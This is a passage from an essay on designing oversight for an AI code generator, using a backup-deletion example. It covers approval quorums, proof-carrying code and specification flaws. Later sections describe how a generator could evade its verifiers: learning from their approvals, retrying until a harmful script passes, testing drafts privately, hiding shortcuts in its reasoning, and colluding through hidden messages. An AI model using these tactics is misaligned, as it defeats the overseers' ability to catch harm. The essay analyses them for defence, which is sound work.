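Some systems let the AI decide when it needs supervision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI and a person. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change or stop an action only if the AI asks and the person chooses to oversee.

Overman and Bayati prove that when the AI benefits from acting alone, doing so can't make the person worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, any gain that either player makes by changing its own behaviour must equal the change in one shared quantity. Second, the person must not benefit simply from being asked more often. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, which makes the result true almost by definition. This reward includes a large penalty for unsafe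 actions and a small one for asking and overseeing.

The shared reward also indicates when asking is worthwhile. In one experiment, the reward fell by 50 points for an unsafe action and by 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring effects on later steps, supervision is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Overman and Bayati then trained two language models to play the game on simulated office tasks. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model also played the person, and the simulation penalised risky choices according to risks the researchers had specified. Real tasks don't come with their risks specified, and a generator with its own aims wouldn't share the reward. The present design doesn't let the generator choose whether to ask, since the multisig runs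 nothing without signatures.

Models also seem to ask too rarely when they do the work themselves. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All of them asked less often when carrying out a sample of these tasks with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but the result supports leaving the decision to a separate verifier that sees the proposed action.

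Many of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, an agent either moved a file to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or deleted it permanently. Across the pairs about reversibility, models went ahead less often when the action was permanent, with a drop of 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some models therefore gave far too little weight to whether an action could be undone.

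Equivalent wordings of the question also changed how often one model acted, by up to 52.5 percentage points. But when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules in a separate test, they made the right decision in at least 97% of cases. "Ask a person before any permanent deletion" is therefore a much better instruction for a verifier than "ask when the risk seems high".

### Steps that nobody can undo

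Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The system blocks some actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code has similar options. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule denying an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to block commands that delete a folder and its contents.

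Operators can often split a dangerous step into a reversible part and a permanent one. For example, the generator could move old backups one at a time into the holding area described earlier, after a quick check. Permanent deletion would be a separate step, for which the verifiers would see a complete list of what would be deleted and what would remain. They would judge the total while somebody could still restore the files, so overlooking a connection between earlier steps would matter less.

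This doesn't work for every kind of harm. Nobody can take back a published password, and a company might not recover a payment to a thief. And a holding area helps only if someone notices the mistake before the system empties it.

People should decide the most serious permanent steps, but they don't have time to decide many. Suppose the company runs 1,000 harmless tasks a day, each task raises one false alarm on average, and a person needs five minutes to resolve an alarm. That is 83 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten full-time employees. If the generator resolves 90% of the alarms by finding another approach, one employee can just about handle the rest.

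Too many permission requests also make people careless. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped them entirely or told the tool to stop asking about terminal commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI checker. Users chose their own mode, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

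Automatic approval can also shift human review to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business users of the checker submit about 25% more code changes, and people may still have to review these before they go into a product. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The operators also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. Waiting is usually safe, but here the company's storage is nearly full, and if it fills up overnight, the next backup will fail. The operators could approve a fallback in advance for cases like this, such as compressing old backups to gain a few days.

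## Can the generator be required to prove its code safe?

The generator can be required to prove that its code avoids some unacceptable actions. It supplies a mathematical proof with the code, and a short program checks the proof without regard to the code's purpose. AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof shows only that the code obeys a precisely written rule, under certain assumptions about how the machine behaves, so somebody still has to judge the rule and the assumptions.

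### Proof-carrying code

A certificate is extra evidence that a generator attaches to a proposal to make it easier to check. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced a kind of certificate for programs that run inside the core of an operating system. They called a program with such a certificate proof-carrying code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the method in more detail. In the terms of the present design, it works like this:

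1. The operators publish a specification, which is a precise statement of what code must do and must not do.
2. The generator writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the specification.
3. The operators' own software reads the program and the specification and calculates a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the specification.
4. A checker confirms that the proof really does prove that formula.
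5. The program runs, as often as the operators like, without further safety checks.

The operators calculate the formula themselves, so the generator can't substitute a correct proof about some other program. Necula points out that most tampering with the program or the proof makes the check fail, and that if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out requiring a safety proof, because the generator can choose code that is easy to prove safe. The operators lose only the safe programs for which the generator can't find a proof.

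### Why a tiny checker is enough

A formal proof is a list of lines. Each line either is an axiom, a statement accepted at the start, or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". A checker only has to compare symbols to confirm that each line follows, so it needs no skill even when finding the proof took extraordinary skill.

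Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argues for provably safe systems, cites a checker for Metamath, a deliberately simple proof language. The checker is about 350 lines of Python and can check all 40,000 Metamath theorems in a few seconds. A programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives a similar figure of 300 lines.

The capability gap therefore doesn't matter when checking the proof. A clever argument can mislead an AI verifier but not a proof checker, because the checker doesn't judge how convincing an argument is. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about honest mistakes in *Prediction*, arguing that an AI can invent nonsense without doing harm because the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. If the checker has no bugs and its axioms are consistent, it never accepts a proof of a false formula, however capable the generator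 is, which is a much stronger guarantee than any panel of AI verifiers can give.

Recent mathematics shows that a proof can be much harder to find than to check. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, with versions in the proof language Lean. Roughly, the theorem says that computing the permanent of a matrix takes far more additions and multiplications than any practical method could use. Experts had tried to prove it since the late 1970s. Lean's checker could confirm the result even though it has no special knowledge of the subject built in.

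Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days turning the proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

Checking takes computing time. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker can check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. However, the current way of rechecking with independent checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

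### A proof about the backup script

Suppose the company wants proof that a script never deletes the newest valid backup. This is slightly stricter than the company's policy of never deleting the only remaining usable one, because keeping the newest guarantees that at least one survives.

Let s be the state of the storage system before a script runs, and let P(s) be its state after script P has finished. Files(s) is the set of backups in state s. Valid(b, s) means that the company could restore the database from backup b, and time(b) is when the system made it. Assume that no two backups have the same time. Then Newest(b, s) means that

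- b is in Files(s),
- Valid(b, s) is true, and
- every other valid backup in Files(s) is older than b.

The specification is one line:

**for every s and every b, if Newest(b, s), then b is in Files(P(s)).**

The words "for every s" matter most because they cover storage systems in any condition, including ones where nearly every file is damaged.

Now take the harmless script, which restores the newest backup on a spare machine, stops if that fails, and otherwise deletes every backup more than thirty days old. Call the newest file n, whether or not it is valid. The generator has to deal with two cases:

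1. **The restoration fails.** The script stops without deleting anything, so the newest valid backup is still there.
2. **The restoration succeeds.** Then n is valid and nothing is newer, so n is the newest valid backup. The generator now has to show that the script doesn't delete n.

It can't show this, because n might itself be more than thirty days old. If the nightly copying had stopped five weeks earlier, n would restore perfectly, and the script would then delete it along with everything else. The script looked harmless but has a serious fault. A verifier might have noticed it, but trying to write the proof was bound to expose it, because the proof can't be finished.

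Adding one line that excludes n from the deletion fixes the script. In the second case, the script now deletes only other files, so n remains. The proof also needs three assumptions about things outside the script: the restoration tool reports success only for valid backups, the delete command removes only the files it is given, and nothing else changes the folder while the script runs.

To prove that the harmful version meets the specification, the generator would have to derive "a recent file is valid" from "a recent file exists", which doesn't follow. The damaged files in the original example make the specification false for this script, so no proof exists, however capable the generator is.

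The formula also covers the pair of scripts that each delete one of the last two backups. Neither script satisfies the specification, because each could run when the file it deletes is the newest valid backup. The generator would have to make each script check that a newer valid backup exists before deleting anything. Both scripts would then be safe in either order, as long as they ran one at a time.

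### How far have such proofs come?

The best-known example of formally verified code from before the current wave of AI is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. No company would ask for that much work to prove something about a storage script.

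In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could do vericoding, which means writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. For most problems, each of the nine models had up to five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
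| Rust, with the Verus tool | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proving, and the operators would have to trust these large programs. The models did worst in Lean, which is the closest of the three to the small checker that makes proof-carrying code attractive. Most of the problems also needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

Bursuc and colleagues report faster progress on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct. The best result rose from 68% in mid-2024 to 96% in 2025, but the 96% counts every program that at least one model could prove correct. The best single model proved 89%.

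Those models are now well out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

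The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the newer proofs cover 239 starting points that developers already used for automated testing, and only inputs smaller than 64 MB. They show only that the programs finish without a crash or a memory error, so an image library could decode every picture wrongly and still pass. Even so, proofs on this scale would have been impractical at the old cost, and memory errors are a common way for attackers to get in.

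A month later, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) described a more demanding kind of proof. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

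Both projects proved properties of the compiled machine instructions, not the source code that programmers read. This means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, so an altered compiler like Thompson's couldn't break a proved property undetected. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common.

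The backup script is far shorter than any of these libraries, but it is awkward to prove safe because it relies on a restoration tool, a database and a storage service. Probably nobody has written an exact description of how those behave.

### What a valid proof can leave out

A checker can have bugs of its own. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's checker and an outdated version of an independent checker both accepted a false proof in July 2026. Developers have since fixed the fault, and Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Under close human supervision, Claude proved one of them consistent, but users of that checker still have to trust the compiler and other software it runs on.

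Operators can require unanimous approval from several proof checkers with hardly any false alarms, because correct checkers all accept the same valid proofs. Requiring it from several AI verifiers would cause more false alarms. A second checker written in another programming language is also unlikely to share a bug with the first.

**The specification may be wrong.** The formula for the backup script only requires the newest valid backup to remain in the folder. A script could satisfy it and still make the backup useless, either by emptying the file but keeping its name or by deleting the password that unlocks it. Replacing "b is in Files(P(s))" with "Valid(b, P(s))" fixes both problems. It still doesn't stop a script that schedules the backup's deletion for the next morning, because P(s) describes the storage system at the moment the script finishes.

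Some faulty specifications are so weak that every program satisfies them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test in which AIs translated mathematics into Lean. The original statement was deliberately wrong: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). One AI's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement never applies, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The company would have the same problem if its definition of a valid backup were so strict that no file met it. There would never be a newest valid backup to protect, and a script that deleted everything would pass.

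In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a flawed Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, an answer that should be negative becomes zero, and Karazoupis used this to make 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the flawed statement is true. Trying the number 20 was enough to show that it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

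Such faults are also common when nobody plants them. In a sample of successful vericoding answers, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

**The description of the program's surroundings may be wrong.** Every proof about a program relies on a description of the machine it runs on and the services it uses. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) treated this as a separate problem and asked how to establish that the host computer behaves as the proof assumes. At PocketOS, a proof that assumed customers could undo any deletion would have been valid, but the assumption was false for the interface the agent used.

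AIs can't yet be relied on to write these descriptions. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, Claude had to model how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description from a well-known research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Nearly all the descriptions written by leading models were grammatically correct, but they scored only around 46% on matching the real software.

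**The translation from intent may be wrong.** Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no computer program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. As a practical example, they report that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof.

This criticism is less damaging for code than it may sound. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish between translating a theorem's statement and translating the argument for it. If the formal statement is faithful, any proof that Lean accepts is good enough, even if it is unrelated to the written argument. Similarly, the company doesn't need the generator to explain its script. It only needs the specification to match the policy, and the specification is one line, which is short enough for people to read.

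Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

### The dispute over provably safe systems

Some researchers want to build much of AI safety on proofs. Tegmark proposes using the most powerful AIs to write programs that come with proofs, instead of deploying those AIs directly. Omohundro would start with dangerous equipment, such as machines that make DNA. The equipment would carry out an action only if a proof showed that the action followed its safety rules. Neither proposal requires anyone to prove that the AI itself is trustworthy, and an AI that can't supply the required proof isn't allowed to act.

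Critics mostly accept that a weak checker can still be right. Their main objection is that safety is hard to define in formal rules. In a 2024 online discussion, one critic argued that safety depends on a whole system, including the people in it, and asked what formal rule for a biology laboratory would block work on weapons without blocking research on defences against them. Another critic had worked in cryptography, where researchers spent decades defining "secure" and still found that their proofs or definitions were wrong. Critics also object that a hostile AI could act through equipment that no proof covers.

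Omohundro replied that laboratories already have safety rules for people, and that the first formal rules could be digital versions of those. In this view, attackers with powerful AIs will soon exploit any rule that isn't exact, so society will have to write exact rules anyway. Omohundro conceded that an attacker might undermine a proof's assumptions, for example by interfering with the manufacture of steel beams that engineers had modelled correctly.

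The discussion also led to a bet on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would build a lock that provably nobody could pick. The participants soon found that much of the difficulty was in defining "pick". The supporter who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10%, because no suitable project seemed to have started.

Since then, the advocates have turned out to be right about the effort required. Proofs that would have taken experts years now take AIs far less work. The critics have been right about specifications, which have become the main source of trouble now that proofs are easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". The backup company would then replace "this script is verified" with "this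 script keeps the newest valid backup, if these three assumptions hold".

The multisig is a much easier case than a biology laboratory because the actions are pieces of code, the company has already written down what it forbids, and the generator can act only through that code if the operators have set up the system properly. A proof that covers only part of the policy is still useful there, because the verifiers can check the rest.

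### Which unacceptable actions can anyone specify?

An action is easiest to specify when it is visible in the state of a computer.

| Unacceptable action | A rule that a proof could establish | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another program's memory | The program reads only its own addresses | Whether the processor behaves like its model |
| Deleting the newest valid backup | The formula above, with the stronger ending | Whether the tools and storage behave as assumed |
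| Sending customer records out of the company | The script connects only to listed addresses | What the listed addresses do with the records |
| Adding a secret password to a login program | The program admits only users with a registered password | Other ways into the system |
| Misleading a customer | None that covers most cases | Whether a true statement gives a false impression |

The rule about customer records forbids something slightly different from what the company fears. It causes some false alarms, because it would also block a harmless connection to a new address, but a program can apply it exactly. Many unacceptable actions can be approximated by a rule that a program can apply exactly, but misleading a customer can't, because whether something is misleading depends on what the customer will believe.

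A backdoor is hard to define in general, but a complete specification of what a program should do makes one easy to rule out, because any hidden behaviour would violate the specification. Such specifications exist for seL4 and some cryptographic software, but most business software has never had one.

### What is left for the AI verifiers

If the generator has to supply proofs, the verifiers have to judge whether the specification matches the written policy, instead of working out whether a long program obeys the specification. This gives them much less text to read.

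One specification can also serve for many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that for some kinds of task, people can define once how to produce the specifications, so the amount of human review stays the same however much code the AI writes. If the company spent 40 hours reviewing its rule for deletions and used it for 1,000 scripts, the review would average 2.4 minutes per script. But a hole in the rule would affect all 1,000 scripts. People should therefore approve the rule, and the generator shouldn't write it, because an AI that has to produce a proof benefits from a weak specification.

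AI verifiers can help by looking for flaws in the specification before anybody relies on it. A verifier could search for a script that satisfies the specification and still loses the data, such as the one that empties the file. Any such script shows that the specification is inadequate, and a weak verifier can recognise one even if it took a stronger AI to find it. The operators can also test the specification on examples whose answers they know. It should reject the harmful backup script and accept the repaired one, and in a folder where some files are damaged, it should identify the right file as the newest valid backup.

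These checks will miss some faults. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs, some of which accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. AI code reviewers have similar miss rates, so specifications are not obviously easier for AIs to judge than code. But the operators can check one specification much more thoroughly than they can check each of a thousand scripts.

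The verifiers also have to look for harm that no specification mentions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect, and a proof that a program never crashes wouldn't rule them out. Anthropic tested four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best. When a verifier finds such a bug, the operators can often add the unwritten rule to the specification. Every later script will then need a proof that it obeys that rule.

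For deletions, the company could give the proof checker a veto and keep the quorum of AI verifiers. A script without a valid proof would never run. The verifiers would review the remaining scripts, along with the specification and its list of assumptions. They would look for problems the proof doesn't cover, such as a task scheduled for the next morning or a storage service that doesn't behave as the proof assumes.

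## What happens when the generator adapts to its verifiers?

A generator can raise its verifiers' miss rate without becoming more capable, by adapting to them. Its developers might train it on the verifiers' approvals, so it learns to write whatever they accept. It might revise a rejected script until one version passes. Or it might collude with the verifiers, which would then approve code they had detected as harmful.

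### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward is the verifiers' approval, a harmful script that looks safe to them gets the same reward as a safe one. If such harmful scripts are easier to write than safe ones, the generator will learn to write them.

Penalizing refused scripts helps only while the verifiers catch enough of the careless ones. Suppose a script earns one point if it runs and frees the storage. A careful script succeeds 60% of the time, because it stops whenever a restoration fails. A careless one never tests a restoration, so it succeeds 90% of the time if the verifiers approve it, but it loses a point if they refuse it.

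| Share of careless scripts caught | Average reward, careless | Average reward, careful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71 | 0.60 |

The generator gets more reward on average from careless scripts than from careful ones once the verifiers catch fewer than about 16% of the careless ones. Training alone can push the catch rate below that level, because the careless scripts that get rewarded are the ones the verifiers missed, and the generator learns to write more like them.

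Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that if breaking a safety rule earns an AI agent more reward on average, even after penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding detection. Baum also doubts that separate training in good behaviour would fix this, since a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart might follow the rules in only one of them. The argument concerns the incentives of AI agents in general, so it doesn't show how often real models end up this way.

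The backup company can avoid the problem by never using the verifiers' verdicts as a reward for the generator. It should also watch for weaker versions of the same pressure. For example, if it tries five generators and keeps the one whose code is refused least often, it may be choosing the one whose faults its verifiers are worst at noticing.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Training against a verifier can also make a model's work easier to check, if the reward depends on more than approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller verifier estimated whether each was correct. Each round had two stages:

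1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that did.

The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round of training corrects them. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility, or how easily someone can check a solution, by giving people 45 seconds to judge each one.

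| What the prover earned a reward for | Accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Highest | Fell, and late solutions were largely unintelligible |
| Helpful and sneaky roles | In between | About the same as before training |
| The verifier's approval only | Eventually fell below 20% in most rounds | No clear improvement |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to training a generator on its verifiers' approvals. The prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After the verifier was retrained on those solutions, the prover usually took longer to fool it in the next round, but the researchers could retrain it only because they knew the right answers.

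The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover stopped getting more robust, perhaps because a similar model can more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern holds for code, a moderate capability gap helps during training.

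Using this method on the backup company's generator would teach it to deceive its verifiers, because the method used a single model, with different instructions, as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The sneaky prover got better at deception over the rounds, and its mistakes became subtler. It would be safer to use a separate model for the sneaky role and keep that model away from real work.

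### Later versions of the game

Training the prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the prover trained to be checkable and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by splitting the job between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

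| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single prover did poorly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

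The translation is harder to trust with code than with math, where the answer is a number and it's easy to confirm that the translator kept it. A translated script is a new program, and showing that two programs always behave the same way can be as hard as showing that one is safe. The multisig should therefore run the translated script, which the verifiers have read, and never the original. The translator might introduce a bug, but it would be in the script the verifiers review.

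Other work replaces the verifier's opinion with something a program can check. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), one model earns a reward for giving another model problems about what programs do. It must also supply the solutions, so it can't win with unsolvable problems. The backup company could similarly require a sneaky generator to name the damaged files that make its script do harm. This would give the operators confirmed examples for training their verifiers.

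*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model to write programs together with proofs. The model can submit its work to a formal verifier several times and see which parts of the proof failed, and the training software calculates the reward from records that the model can't fake. This removes the incentive to sound convincing, but the model still has an incentive to satisfy the specification in whatever way is easiest. For example, a script that empties the newest backup but keeps its name would earn full reward under the weak formula from the previous section.

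### A penalty on the wrong text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a verifier could read this for signs of bad intent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could work far better than looking only at what the model did. This helps weak verifiers, but only as long as the reasoning stays honest.

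Google later found out by accident what happens when training puts pressure on that text. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on a new model. It included an account of a training run that had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

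| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the features in the second row rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many silent shortcuts as before.

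The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Verifiers in the present design read the script and a note on its purpose, but a penalty could affect the note in the same way. If training punished every note that admitted a risk, the generator might keep taking risks but stop admitting them. The problem also goes beyond one accident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

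### A hundred attempts

A generator doesn't need any training to benefit from trying again. If verifiers approve each harmful version with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N versions passes is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table also includes the five independent verifiers from the earlier discussion of quorums.

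| Miss rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032% (5-of-5 rule) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 5.8% (3-of-5 rule) | 16% | 70% | 99.7% |
| 20% (one verifier) | 49% | 99% | Practically certain |

Real attempts aren't independent. A generator that submits the same script 100 times may get the same refusal every time, in which case the formula overestimates the chance of approval. But if the verifiers explain their refusals, the generator can use each explanation to improve its next attempt. Suppose the chance of approval starts at 1% and grows by half after every refusal. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is approved would then be about 73%, compared with 10% if it stayed at 1% per attempt.

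Limiting attempts is the simplest defence. With three attempts and a constant miss rate of 1%, a harmful script gets through 3% of the time. The limit has to cover everything the generator does to the same files, or the generator could present a fourth attempt as a new task. Even then, a generator that tried three times on each of 50 tasks would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful script approved.

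The system could also require more approvals after each refusal. If three of the five verifiers had to approve the first version, four the second and all five the third, a harmful script would pass 6.5% of the time, instead of 16% with three approvals throughout. Hardly any harmless scripts would be affected, since few need a second attempt. Requiring more approvals doesn't help when the verifiers all miss the same problem, so a restoration test would be a better addition for the later attempts.

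These limits don't cover attempts that the generator never submits to the multisig. If the generator can run a copy of the verifiers' model, it can test its drafts privately and submit only one that passes. This takes less compute when the verifiers are weaker. Operators should choose verifiers that the generator can't query, and keep the verifiers' instructions secret.

### Refusals as evidence

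A refused script may be harmful, so the operators should trust the generator slightly less after each refusal. Suppose the generator tries to do harm in 1 task in 10,000. As in the earlier example, the verifiers refuse 90% of harmful proposals and 1% of harmless ones. If the refusals are independent, each one multiplies the odds of bad intent by 0.9/0.01, or 90.

| Refusals | Chance of bad intent, independent refusals | Chance of bad intent, related refusals |
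|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 7.5% |

The last column is more realistic for several versions of one script, because verifiers often repeat a misunderstanding. It assumes that after verifiers wrongly refuse one harmless version, they refuse the next harmless version 30% of the time, so a second refusal multiplies the odds by only 3.

Three refusals on one task are a good reason to ask a person for help, but they are weak evidence that the generator is misbehaving. Refusals on unrelated tasks are much stronger evidence, particularly if the verifiers keep objecting to the same thing. If the backup company found that scripts for the database, the website and the payroll system all lacked a safety check, it should stop the generator and investigate. The company needs to keep refused scripts as carefully as approved ones to notice such a pattern.

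### Could the AIs cooperate?

So far we have assumed that the verifiers are honest but fallible. If they were willing to help the generator, the quorum would be worthless, however well they could read code. Collusion requires verifiers to approve something they recognise as harmful, so verifiers that fail together because they share blind spots aren't colluding.

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion fail, even among untrusted superintelligent AIs. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column applies them to the backup company.

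| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | The backup company |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | One generator and three verifiers |
| Some of them are enough | All of them have to take part | Two verifiers are enough under the 2-of-3 rule |
| Similar AIs | Different histories and opposed goals | Depends on which models it chose |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Verifiers can't confer, but all of them read what the generator writes |
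| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Many steps a day, and the generator learns the results |
| All of them know these circumstances | They don't | The models may have read about such designs during training |

Drexler's strongest point is that the conditions that make collusion harder are also normal good engineering. A company that wants reliable answers would use several different models anyway, have some criticise the others, and give each only the information its task needs. If any one critic can expose a deceptive answer, the deception works only if every critic colludes, with no chance to coordinate beforehand.

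The backup company does poorly on several of these conditions, but it can improve. If a deletion requires all three approvals, one honest verifier is enough to stop it. Starting each verifier afresh for every step prevents it from building a relationship with the generator. This conflicts with the earlier advice that one verifier should read the history, but that verifier can work from a plain record of requests and actions. Removing comments from the script and withholding the note from at least one verifier would also give the generator less room to pass messages to the verifiers.

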